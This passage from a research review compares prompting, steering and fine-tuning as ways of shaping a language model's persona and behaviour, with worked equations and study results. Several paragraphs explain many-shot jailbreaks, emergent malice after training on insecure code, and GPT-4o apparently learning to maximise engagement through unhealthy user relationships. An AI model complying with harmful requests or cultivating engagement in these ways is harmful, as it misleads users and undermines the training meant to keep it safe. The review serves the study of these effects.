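log *o* = *a* · *m* + *b* + γ*N*^(1−α)

The constant *b* is now the log-odds with no steering and no examples. For a persona that the model would not normally adopt, *b* is negative. The model reaches even odds when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at this number of examples:

*N** = [−(*a* · *m* + *b*)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose that *b* is −6, γ is 1.5 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the crossover comes at (6/1.5)², or 16 examples. Steering that adds 3 to the log-odds brings it down to (3/1.5)², or 4, and steering that subtracts 3 pushes it up to (9/1.5)², or 36. The probabilities of the persona at each of these points are:

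| Examples in the prompt | Log-odds lowered by 3 | No steering | Log-odds raised by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 5% | 50% |
| 16 | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 36 | 50% | 95% | 99.8% |

The same steering changes almost nothing when the prompt contains no examples but determines the outcome when it contains 16, so someone who tested the steered model only with an empty prompt could easily miss its effect.

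The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B and five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 statements. The researchers varied the number of examples and the steering strength, averaged the model's answers over 100 random sets of examples at each setting, and fitted the four constants to the averages. The held-out data behind the 0.98 correlation came from steering strengths that they had left out of the fitting. Predicted and actual crossover points correlated at 0.97.

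The equation did about as well on most other models and tasks. The overall correlation was 0.98 for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B, though it fell to 0.91 for Qwen's crossover points. The correlation was 0.96 for a task without a persona, in which the model had to learn swapped labels for the mood of financial news. It was 0.87 for traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

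The equation fits impressively well, but the data it fits are smooth averages. Each time, the researchers fitted the constants to one persona and then predicted the results of new steering strengths for that same persona, so the equation does not predict how a model will respond to a persona that was not used to fit the constants. Very strong steering broke the pattern and pushed the answers towards chance, and steering had no clear effect on one model, Phi-4-mini. The equation also fitted well when the labels were swapped, which shows that it is general but means that a good fit is not evidence that a character is involved.

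### Whether training shifts the same odds

Bigelow and colleagues tested prompts and steering but not training, so the selection view must also assume that alignment training works by changing *b*. With the numbers above, training towards a persona might add 3 to *b*, so that 4 examples would have the same effect as 16 did before, and training against it might subtract 3, so that a user would need 36. This extrapolates from the study, though Berczi and colleagues have since applied the same approach to fine-tuning.

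Training might also change γ, so that each example counts for more or less than before. Or it might change what the persona says once selected, which the equation does not include. Only a change in *b* would be selection in the strict sense. Even if training and prompts had additive effects on the log-odds, that alone would not show that they act through the same internal cause.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) gives an early reason to expect training to change more than *b*. It fits a Bayesian equation to the in-context learning of networks at each stage of fine-tuning on the synthetic GINC data. One part of the equation represents the initial probability of each hidden concept, and another represents how well the network has learned that concept. Fine-tuning changed both. The learning part changed after about the same number of training examples in networks of every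 size, while the initial probabilities changed much more slowly in larger networks. If real language models behaved the same way, selection would explain less of what training does as models grew, but networks trained on a handful of artificial concepts are very different from a chat assistant.

### The case for the persona selection model

Marks and colleagues argue that training also selects a character, based mostly on how training generalises. On their account, training a model to give answer *y* to input *x* should make the assistant more like the sort of character who would say *y* in response to *x*, in other respects as well. They cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds also began to answer other questions as though it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. The training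 examples did not mention states, but a person who uses the old bird names probably lived when there were 38.

In a related experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on descriptions instead of examples. The descriptions were many paraphrases of a sentence saying that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they then told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Putting such a description in a system prompt would have the same effect. A natural interpretation is that the training sentences and the prompt both give the model information about the same character, which it then plays.

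Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment that combined training with prompting. Researchers trained a model to respond like the good Terminator of the second film, but the model behaved like the evil one when the prompt set the year as 1984, when the first film takes place. The training had apparently made the Terminator the likely speaker, and the date determined which version of him. Marks and colleagues explain some jailbreaks in the same way. A prompt with a great many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests gives overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies, which outweighs the evidence from training. In the equation, *N* is large enough to overcome a very negative *b*.

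Some evidence from inside the models supports this view. Marks and colleagues cite persona vectors that shift in response to training data, system prompts and examples. They also cite a direction associated with being an assistant, which already exists in base models and seems to represent helpful, professional people there. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors taken from early in pretraining still steer the finished model towards the same traits. It concludes that pretraining sets the persona and later training "only tunes its volume", suppressing it most strongly during DPO.

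That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. The experiment shows that an old direction still works when researchers steer the model with it. This is good evidence that pretraining built the direction and later training left it usable, but not that later training changed the model's behaviour by moving along it. Marks and colleagues also caution that features that survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret with present tools than features that later training creates. If so, researchers would keep finding the features that favour the selection view.

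They also call the strictest version of the view, that fine-tuning only conditions the pretrained model on new evidence, "somewhat too strong". One reason is an experiment in which a user's message promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails. The message broke off before the result, and the researchers had the model complete it. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The base model gave each about even odds across many versions of the test. A pure predictor playing an assistant should not predict that a user's coin will favour the assistant. Evidently, either training had also changed how the model predicted the world around the character, or else the assistant's preferences had affected what it wrote as the user.

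Another reason is that some internal features appear only after alignment training. In one study, these made up less than 1 per cent of all features, but they were related to behaviours that matter a good deal in an assistant, such as refusing requests and responding to false information.

### Objections

One reader commenting on the post by Marks and colleagues objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as well. Training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people. According to the persona selection model, this happens because such code implies malice. But most people who write insecure code are careless or badly taught. If the trained model had stayed harmless, the reader argued, the theory's supporters would have said that it had correctly inferred a careless programmer.

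One author replied that the training examples do not look like ordinary carelessness. About a sixth of them add an unrequested command that opens a file to every user of the computer. The author also argued that the rarity of malicious programmers does not matter, because the comparison is with the same model before training. This is correct in terms of log-odds. If malicious people are even slightly more likely than others to write such code, each example should raise the odds of malice, however low they were at first.

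But this determines only the direction of the change, not its size, and a theory that allows anything from almost no spread to a great deal is hard to refute. The reader conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away. Predictions made before an experiment would settle the matter better than either side's interpretation of known results.

Other critics doubt that heavy reinforcement learning only selects among existing characters. A network can learn to play Go at a superhuman level from random weights, so training can build goal-directed behaviour without any human characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence on how far training does this in language models. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data. In another, small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to gain an ability that the base model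 lacked. A reader of the post suggested that some of GPT-4o's unhealthy relationships with users probably had no precedent in pretraining text, and that the model had learned to maximise engagement.

Proponents of this view reply that their account never ruled out new abilities. For instance, no character in the pretraining data knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools, but training teaches the model that the assistant does. They also argue that reusing a character is the easiest way for training to reach its goal, because developers ask for behaviour that a knowledgeable and decent person would show. They accept that this could change as reinforcement learning grows, though they had not noticed their account becoming a worse guide during 2025.

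If, as this defence allows, a character can acquire skills, habits and preferences that no earlier character had, then "selection" covers both choosing a persona and building one. A prompt can choose a persona, but it is much less clear whether it can build one. To the extent that it can't, prompting and training would be doing different things.

Marks and colleagues also raise the possibility that training builds new machinery for choosing between existing characters. They imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be well informed but to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, so that neither character lies. In the second case, training has added a switch between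 two characters learned in pretraining. A user could get the same denials by prompting for Bob. The prompted and trained models would then both play Bob, but the prompt would select him in one and the new switch would select him in the other.

*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* questions whether the assistant is one character among many. It responds to an exchange between the philosopher David Chalmers and Jack Lindsey, Marks's co-author. Chalmers had argued that Claude does not role-play the assistant but "realizes" it. Lindsey asked what the model was then doing when it wrote John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript. If it only role-plays Kennedy, something must make the assistant different, and Lindsey thought much of the evidence suggested there was no such difference.

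*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* attributes the difference to how well each character fits the model's situation. A model that believes it is President Kennedy will find that it cannot sign a cheque or phone his wife, and that it knows every common programming language. A model that believes it is an AI assistant will find users, files and a Python interpreter, much as it expected. Developers can choose some of the assistant's traits freely, such as its name. Other traits can be corrected by what the model has read about language models, by the results of its actions during reinforcement learning, and perhaps by information about its own internal states. The post predicts that if developers told a model it was Kennedy and then trained it at length on programming tasks, they would struggle to preserve that self-model.

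The post compares the lack of any clear internal difference between the assistant and Kennedy to a human case. A man who comes to believe that he is Jesus presumably still represents the world with much the same brain machinery, and the change may be small and in an unexpected place.

A reader replied that the objection confuses the network with the character. A rational Kennedy would be baffled by a Python interpreter, but the network that writes his lines can still accurately represent that it is a language model able to play many characters, that its developers have tuned it towards one of them, and that it is currently playing another. On this account, the assistant is special only in being the default character.

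The selection view can account for much of the objection. Every programming task a model solves is strong evidence that it is not Kennedy, so Bayesian updating would also lead away from him. The view cannot so easily account for a model learning something about itself that was true of no character in its pretraining data, because updating the odds on a fixed list of characters cannot add a new one. Long reinforcement learning gives a model far more opportunity to learn such a thing than a persona prompt of a few sentences does.

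## The argument that reading a prompt amounts to updating the weights

Another argument for a shared mechanism is that when a model reads examples in a prompt, its attention layers do something equivalent to training on them. If so, prompting is a temporary kind of fine-tuning, and a prompt and a training set with the same content should have similar effects.

The training in question is gradient descent, the procedure described earlier of repeatedly adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error.

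### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, studied a very simple task. The prompt contains pairs of numbers *x* and *y* related by a hidden linear rule, and the network has to predict *y* for a new *x*. A programmer could solve this by training a separate model, *y* = *wx*. If *w* starts at zero, one step of gradient descent on *N* examples changes it to:

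*w* = (*η*/*N*) Σ *yᵢxᵢ*

Here *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The prediction for the new *x* is then:

*wx* = (*η*/*N*) Σ *yᵢ*(*xᵢx*)

An attention layer can calculate the right-hand side without any training. The layer scores each earlier token by how well it matches the current one, then adds up the tokens' contents in proportion to their scores. If the score is *xᵢx* and the content is *yᵢ*, the result is the same sum.

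Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new *x* is 3, and *η* is 0.4. Gradient descent gives *w* = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so it predicts 2 × 3 = 6. Attention gives the two examples scores of 3 and 6, computes 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and multiplies by 0.2, which also gives 6.

Von Oswald and colleagues simplified the network to make the match exact. They put each *x* and its *y* in a single token and removed the softmax, a step in ordinary attention that turns the scores into positive weights adding up to 1.

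They then trained small networks on a stream of new regression problems to see whether training would produce such a layer. A one-layer network learned to make almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, and after a simple rescaling, its weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand. Networks with several layers did better than the same number of steps of plain gradient descent, and behaved more like a variant that also corrects for the curvature of the error. When they restored softmax and other standard components, the match was still good but less close.

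Even for this task, researchers disagree about which algorithm transformers learn. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they learn a second-order method, which uses curvature as well as slope, rather than gradient descent.

Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that language models learn from prompts in a similar way, though they expected their findings to explain only part of a complex process. Even if they are right, the network in their experiments trains a tiny model, *w*, that exists only in its activations, whereas alignment training changes the network's own weights. A network could therefore run gradient descent on a temporary model of the user's examples without changing in anything like the way that fine-tuning on those examples would change it.

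### The claim about real language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the claim that matters more here, which is that a prompt acts like fine-tuning of the language model itself. They also removed the softmax, and then rearranged the equation for attention. Each token in the prompt has a key *kᵢ*, which determines its score, and a value *vᵢ*, which holds its content. If *q* is the vector that the current token compares with the keys, the output is:

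(*W*₀ + Σ *vᵢkᵢ*ᵀ)*q*

*W*₀ stands for what attention would do without the examples, and the sum looks like a change to *W*₀. A step of gradient descent on a linear layer has the same form, with an error signal in place of *vᵢ* and a training input in place of *kᵢ*. Dai and colleagues therefore called the values "meta-gradients". This is an analogy, because an error signal shrinks as the model's predictions improve, and the algebra doesn't require a value to shrink.

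The researchers tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification tasks. They either gave a model up to 32 examples in a prompt or fine-tuned it on the same examples, in the same order, for one pass. Fine-tuning changed only the weights that produce keys and values. Of the questions that fine-tuning corrected, prompting also corrected 86 per cent in the smaller model and 89 per cent in the larger one. The researchers also compared how the two methods changed the output of the attention layers, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger one, compared with about zero for random changes.

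The overlap in corrected answers is less impressive than it sounds, because prompting worked so much better than fine-tuning. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model scored 70.5 per cent with no examples, 73.9 per cent after fine-tuning and 92.7 per cent with examples in the prompt. Prompting therefore corrected at least three quarters of the model's wrong answers, so it was bound to correct many of the ones that fine-tuning corrected.

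*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) reports a more serious problem with the similarity scores. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output to the same length before subtracting the output without examples. Scaling leaves part of that original output in both changes, which makes them look alike. Deutch and colleagues calculated that two unrelated random changes, if large enough, would score 0.25, higher than either model's average. Without the scaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

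They also ran the comparison on a network with random weights, which cannot learn anything from a prompt. On four of five tasks, the changes from prompting and from fine-tuning resembled each other at least as closely in this network as in the trained model. A second measure, based on where the model's attention goes, was more favorable to the theory, since the trained model scored higher on three of the five tasks. But a similarity that also appears in a network incapable of in-context learning can't explain in-context learning.

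Deutch and colleagues also point to a structural difference. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. In fine-tuning, the change to a layer also depends on the layers after it, because the error is traced back from the model's output. They designed a version of gradient descent that trains each layer without information from later ones. Its similarity to prompting was higher, at 0.17 on average, but still low.

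### What a network can do and what it does

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that this research conflates the claim that some set of weights would make a transformer perform gradient descent on its prompt with the claim that pretraining on ordinary text produces such weights. The networks in the regression experiments were trained only on regression problems laid out as examples, while a language model is trained on books and web pages, few of which have that format.

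They also compared the hand-built weights with real ones. In a model with the dimensions of LLaMA 7B, the construction by von Oswald and colleagues would require more than 99.99 per cent of the numbers in two of the model's matrices to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. The construction also divides by the number of examples, so its weights would have to change whenever a user added one, and it is undefined if there are none.

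They also argue that the order of examples in a prompt often makes a large difference, whereas gradient descent on a whole batch averages the error over all the examples, so their order doesn't matter. Deutch and colleagues reply that training on one example at a time, as Dai and colleagues had done, easily fixes this. That answers the argument in principle, but when Shen and colleagues measured how much LLaMA 7B's predictions varied over ten orderings of eight examples, prompting was still considerably more sensitive to order than the common training methods that depend on it.

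Finally, they found that LLaMA 7B's ten most probable next tokens overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples than between two prompts with the examples in a different order. This baseline is useful, but it favours the critics because reordering examples is a small change. Fine-tuned models also overlapped little with one another when the learning rate and length of training differed, so some of the gap may arise because fine-tuning on a handful of examples gives erratic results. With eight examples, fine-tuning reached only 42 per cent accuracy at sorting news stories by topic, compared with 69 per cent with 512.

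### An exact equivalence for one query at a time

The objection about simplified attention does not apply to *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025), because its result holds for attention with softmax. The result is exact and concerns a transformer block, which is an attention layer followed by a feedforward network that processes each token's vector separately.

Let *a* be the output of attention at the current token without the prompt, and let Δ*a* be the change that the prompt causes. If *W* is the first weight matrix of the feedforward network, the prompt changes the result of that multiplication from *Wa* to *W*(*a* + Δ*a*). To get the same result without the prompt, we need a change in the weights that satisfies:

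(*W* + Δ*W*)*a* = *W*(*a* + Δ*a*)

This simplifies to Δ*Wa* = *W*Δ*a*. Many matrices satisfy it, and Dherin and colleagues prove that the smallest is:

Δ*W* = (*W*Δ*a*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

Here ‖*a*‖² is the squared length of *a*. The matrix has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single vector. That is an even lower rank than the adapters in most LoRA training have.

Take a case with two dimensions, where *W* doubles every vector, *a* = (1, 0) and Δ*a* = (0, 1). With the prompt, the output is 2 × (1, 1) = (2, 2). To find the equivalent change in the weights, we calculate *W*Δ*a* = (0, 2) and multiply it, as a column, by the row (1, 0). The squared length of *a* is 1, so the result is:

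Δ*W* = [0 0; 2 0]

The new matrix *W* + Δ*W* is [2 0; 2 2], where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying it by (1, 0) gives (2, 2), so the changed weights reproduce the effect of the prompt exactly.

Now keep the same changed weights and ask a different question. For simplicity, suppose that the prompt always adds (0, 1) to the output of attention, whatever the query:

| Query | *a* | Original weights, no prompt | Original weights, with prompt | Changed weights, no prompt |
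|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Second | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 4) | (0, 2) |
| Third | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−2, 2) | (−2, −2) |

The new weights have no effect on the second query, because Δ*W* changes nothing for a vector at right angles to the *a* used to compute it. On the third query, they push the output in the opposite direction from the way the prompt pushes it.

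The second query needs its own update, [0 0; 0 2]. A single matrix can work for the first two queries, but none works for both the first and third, because a matrix that sends (1, 0) to (0, 2) must send (−1, 0) to (0, −2). Adding a constant to the output would solve this in our example, but in a real model attention makes Δ*a* itself depend on the query, so a constant would not be enough.

The main difference from training is that fine-tuning makes one change to the weights and uses it for every query, while the weight change equivalent to a prompt is different for each query. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that someone using their formula would have to recalculate the update for each new token the model generates. They conclude that a fixed update probably can't represent a context exactly in a general transformer.

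A single weight update can sometimes come close to reproducing a prompt's effect across queries. On a regression task with a one-layer network, researchers calculated the exact updates for up to 100 queries and found the single matrix that best fitted all of them. The more queries they used, the better this matrix reproduced the prompt's effect on new ones. But the prompt in this task only had to convey a linear rule. A persona prompt that affects answers about birthplaces, politics and poetry in different ways may be much harder to compress into one matrix.

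The equivalence extends to realistic networks. Real blocks have additional connections that carry the attention output past the feedforward network, so the full theorem also requires changing a constant vector in each block. Dherin and colleagues tested it on a network with ten layers, and the outputs agreed to about one part in a million. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, proved a similar result for blocks like those in Google's Gemma models.

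But the result is too general to reveal much about learning. It holds for any prompt, for a network with random weights, and for older architectures that learn poorly from prompts. In the earlier notation, a prompt contributes *W*Δ*x* to a layer's output and training contributes Δ*Wx*. For any single *x* other than zero, some Δ*W* makes these equal. Dherin and colleagues call the update "implicit" because the model never computes it, and say only that the output is the same as if the weights had changed.

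They also show that the updates for successive prompt tokens add up in the same way as steps of gradient descent. They acknowledge that this is partly algebra, since any series of additions can be written that way if each step has its own suitably chosen error function. Their better evidence is a linear regression experiment in which they fine-tuned the feedforward weights on the same examples that they put in the prompt. Fine-tuning reduced the error at a similar rate to the implicit updates, and the two changes in the weights pointed in similar directions. The resemblance to fine-tuning therefore goes beyond algebra in a network trained on regression, but the experiment doesn't show whether the same is true of a language model.

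### Fine-tuning on the examples in a prompt

In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) tested this on Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They put examples of a task in the prompt and recorded the output of every attention layer while the model answered new questions. They then trained the model on the same examples with SFT and recorded its activations on the same questions without the prompt.

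The two sets of activations were not similar, although they should have been if reading examples were equivalent to training on them. They were most similar in the first and last layers, where a model mostly deals with individual tokens, and least similar in the middle layers, where the researchers expected it to process the examples as a whole. Other studies have found that SFT and in-context learning generalise differently.

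Mishra and colleagues then tried to make the trained model work more like the prompted one. For each training question, they recorded the model's activations with the other examples in its prompt, then trained it to reproduce those activations without the examples. They call this step IA2, for "ICL Activation Alignment", and they followed it with ordinary SFT on the correct answers.

The results below are for Qwen3 4B with four examples per task. The number in brackets is the calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

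| Task | Examples in the prompt | SFT only | IA2 only | IA2, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 85.4% (0.13) | 65.2% (0.22) | 82.7% (0.28) | 90.4% (0.06) |
| Sentiment of financial news | 63.6% (0.12) | 67.4% (0.31) | 63.1% (0.24) | 78.7% (0.16) |
| Science, multiple choice | 87.7% (0.07) | 88.3% (0.07) | 90.4% (0.09) | 91.7% (0.05) |
| True-or-false reasoning | 66.0% (0.07) | 52.4% (0.29) | 62.2% (0.16) | 62.4% (0.29) |
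| Topics of news stories | 30.0% (0.13) | 27.9% (0.52) | 24.0% (0.11) | 31.8% (0.35) |

Adding the IA2 step made SFT more accurate on all five tasks and better calibrated on four. The data were the same with and without it, and only the starting point for SFT differed. So the prompted activations contained something useful that the model did not learn from SFT alone on the same examples.

It is less clear how far this extends beyond small datasets. SFT on four examples tends to overfit, meaning the model learns accidental features of those examples, while prompting with four examples causes less of this problem. The low similarity could partly arise because the prompted model has learned the task and the fine-tuned model hasn't. The science questions are the best check on this, because SFT and prompting were almost equally accurate there, but the published similarity scores are averages over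 many tasks.

The researchers also compared the weight changes. The changes from SFT alone had almost nothing in common with those from IA2, and they conclude that SFT alone practically can't reach the weights that IA2 produces. This seems too strong. A model has so many weights that two unrelated changes will nearly always have almost nothing in common, and many different changes may have similar effects. Models trained with IA2 and then SFT shared about 39 per cent of their weight directions with models trained with IA2 alone, but that is hardly surprising, since IA2 was their starting point.

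A further experiment used training answers that the model had written with examples in its prompt. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3 4B scored 56.4 per cent without examples and 76.4 per cent with four of them. After SFT on its prompted answers, it scored an average of 66.4 per cent without examples, though the results varied a great deal between runs. After training on both the answers and the activations, it scored 77.0 per cent. In this case at least, learning to imitate its prompted answers did not give the model all of the prompt's benefit.

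Matching activations does not guarantee success either. When the model had to write out answers to science questions, it scored 15.4 per cent with no examples and no training, but 6.9 per cent after IA2. SFT then raised the score to 40.8 per cent, slightly above the 37.5 per cent the model achieved with a prompt.

### Writing a prompt into the weights

IA2 is a recent method related to context distillation, which Askell and colleagues introduced in 2021. Context distillation trains a student model to answer without a prompt the way its teacher answers with one. Its purpose is mostly practical, since a long system prompt makes every answer slower and more expensive.

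Earlier versions of the method train the student on a fixed set of answers written by the teacher. The student therefore gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the student write the answers instead:

1. The student answers a question without the prompt.
2. The teacher reads the prompt, the question and the student's answer, and gives its own probabilities for the next token at each point in that answer.
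3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The quantity that training reduces is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which at each position in the answer is:

Σ *P*ₛ(*y*) log [*P*ₛ(*y*) / *P*ₜ(*y*)]

*P*ₛ(*y*) is the student's probability for token *y*, *P*ₜ(*y*) is the teacher's, and the sum runs over the possible tokens. The sum is zero only when the two probabilities are equal for every token. Because each term is weighted by the student's probability, the student mainly learns to avoid tokens to which the teacher gives low probability.

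In two examples, distilling a prompt into the model's weights improved its performance more than the prompt itself did. A system prompt written for medical questions raised Llama 3.2 3B's score from 59.4 to 66.4 per cent. Without the prompt, the model scored 71.0 per cent after the older kind of distillation and 76.3 per cent after the new kind. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, a prompt containing lessons from earlier games raised Qwen3 4B's success rate from 9.4 to 48.4 per cent, and distilling those lessons raised it to 53.9 per cent.

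These results show that one fixed change to the weights can improve performance on a narrow task at least as much as a prompt does, even though no fixed change is likely to reproduce the prompt's effect exactly. Distillation also does more than copy the prompt, since the students did better without the prompt than the original model did with it. This may be because the students train on many similar questions, and so learn to apply the advice more consistently than a model that has the advice only in its prompt.

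However, distillation gives no evidence that ordinary training has the same effect as a prompt, because distillation trains the student to match the prompted model's behaviour. When developers train a model on answers written by people, or reward it for correct code, there may be no prompt that would produce the behaviour they want, and the training does not aim to reproduce the effect of one. Character training of the kind Maiya and colleagues published is an intermediate case, because a prompted teacher supplies the preferred answers but the student learns only from their text.

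A model with a prompt distilled into its weights may still work differently inside from one that reads the prompt. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled prompts into models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and then gave them the prompts again. A model that has absorbed a prompt should do no worse when given it again, but in 8 of 14 set-ups returning the prompt lowered accuracy, and it often turned correct answers into wrong ones. In the other six, the prompt either still helped, which suggests that the weights had not absorbed all of it, or made little difference.

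Their explanation is that distillation trains only the model's behaviour without the prompt, so its behaviour with the prompt can drift. They added a penalty for answering differently when the prompt was present. The penalty reduced the share of correct answers that the prompt overturned in 12 of the 14 set-ups, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 percentage points. In a case study, it also made the model's internal states with and without the prompt considerably more alike.

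Restoring a prompt after distilling it into the weights could cause harm whether or not the two work through the same mechanism. The weights and the prompt might act on separate variables that interfere with each other. Or they might push the same variable in the same direction, so that using both pushes it too far. Accuracy scores can't distinguish these cases, but researchers could do so by measuring that variable with the prompt alone, the distillation alone and both together.

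## The view that prompting and fine-tuning are different kinds of learning

The best argument for treating prompting and fine-tuning as different kinds of learning is that a prompted model and a fine-tuned model can be right equally often and still make different mistakes. If reading examples in a prompt were equivalent to training on them, a model would learn the same thing from the same examples either way. Several research teams have tested this by giving a model the same examples in a prompt and through fine-tuning, then comparing how it handles new cases.

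The mistakes matter because a few examples never fully determine a rule. Suppose the pair (3, 80) is labeled "Baz" and (70, 12) is labeled "Rud". The label could depend on the first number, the second, or which of the two is larger. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some of these rules to others.

### Sorting pairs of numbers

*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares the two biases on a task of this kind, mainly in Llama 3 8B. Each input was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99. With the first number on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical, a straight line separated the Baz pairs from the Rud pairs. The researchers varied the angle of this line. At 0° or 90°, the label depends on only one of the numbers; at 45°, on which number is larger; and at 30° or 60°,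 on a less familiar combination of the two.

The researchers gave the prompted model up to 200 examples of each label, followed by a new pair. For each number of examples, they also fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the same examples in the same order. They tested both versions on all 10,000 possible pairs.

Both versions learned at a similar speed and reached similar accuracy, but the fine-tuned model was more confident, and their answers formed different patterns on the grid. With few examples, the prompted model tended to reuse the label of any example that shared a number with the new pair. If (37, 20) was a Baz, it was more likely to answer Baz for other pairs beginning with 37. Its answers were also biased towards the rule "which number is larger". The line that best fitted them was steeper than a true line at 30° and shallower than one at 60°. Traces of both biases remained after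 200 examples of each label.

The fine-tuned model also did better when the line was at 0°, 45° or 90°, but its bias towards 45° was weaker than with prompting. On this measure the two methods differ in degree, as we would expect if both start from the same pretrained tendencies and fine-tuning weakens some of them.

The order of the labels had a more striking effect. When the examples in the prompt strictly alternated between the two labels, the model gave every new pair the same label, even pairs that the prompt had labeled the other way. It was continuing the pattern of labels regardless of the numbers. Longer repeating patterns, such as one of eight labels, had little or no effect. The researchers ran this test only on prompts, so it doesn't directly show that fine-tuning is immune. However, a fine-tuned model is given only one pair when it answers, so its input contains no sequence of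 labels to continue.

### What happens inside the model

Confavreux and colleagues also recorded the activations at the last token in every layer and measured how similar they were for different pairs of numbers. The prompted and fine-tuned models showed similar patterns in the early layers. By the middle layers, the fine-tuned model's activations had collapsed into two clusters pointing in opposite directions, one for each label. The prompted model's activations continued to vary with the numbers in every layer. They also differed between pairs that appeared in the prompt and pairs that did not, regardless of their labels.

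The researchers ran two controls to test whether the collapse was a side effect of one way of training. When they trained a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights, the collapse was weaker, but the activations still resembled those from full fine-tuning much more than those from prompting. In the second control, they froze the matrix that converts the model's final vector into token probabilities, and the collapse remained. It appeared as performance improved and kept growing after performance levelled off.

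The LoRA control is especially useful because it shows how much two ways of training differ from each other. If they had differed as much as either differed from prompting, the contrast between training and prompting would mean little. The study has no matching baseline for prompting, since every prompt used examples and none described the rule. This gap matters because Davidson and colleagues found that examples and instructions can rely on mostly different attention heads.

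Qwen3 8B showed the same contrast between collapse and preserved structure, and LoRA again weakened the collapse. The prompted versions of Gemma 3 12B and 27B had the same biases as Llama, but the researchers did not report fine-tuning these models. When they replaced the numbers with adjectives from "Abysmal" to "Amazing", the prompted model learned more slowly, and its biases were weaker but still present.

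Studies of ordinary language tasks found related differences. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on the same question-answering task. In the first half of the network, prompting with examples grouped the questions by subject, while fine-tuning mixed the subjects together. In the second half, the fine-tuned model's activations separated the possible answers more clearly. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (Janapati and Ji, 2024) estimated how many independent ways a model's activations vary across inputs. The number was consistently higher for prompting. These results fit Mishra and colleagues' finding that prompted and fine-tuned activations differ most in the middle layers.

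Confavreux and colleagues conclude that a prompted model is probably using assumptions from pretraining to infer the task, rather than literally performing gradient descent. Dherin and colleagues found close agreement between a prompt's implicit weight changes and fine-tuning, but in a network trained on regression problems. Both results can be true because a network trained only on regression has no learned tendency to compare numbers or continue lists. Confavreux and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They did not alter the activations to test whether the collapse causes the difference in biases.

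### Drawing conclusions from facts

Classifying number pairs requires a model to find a rule, but other tasks require it to work out what follows from facts it has learned. Berglund and colleagues showed that models fine-tuned on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that "B is A", a failure known as the reversal curse. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models have the same difficulty when the statements are in the prompt.

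Researchers fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on sets of facts, or put an entire set in its prompt. Most of the facts used nonsense words, so the model could not have learned those facts in pretraining. A model given "trillips are taller than zax", for instance, should infer that zax are shorter than trillips. Other tests used syllogisms, which require combining two facts: if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C.

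On average, the model drew these conclusions better when the facts were in its prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. Prompting worked very well on the original reversal-curse data. Fine-tuning could also produce correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger, connected body of knowledge. A natural explanation for the overall gap is that attention can draw on every relevant sentence in a prompt as the model answers, whereas after fine-tuning the model has to recover the facts from its weights with only the question as a cue.

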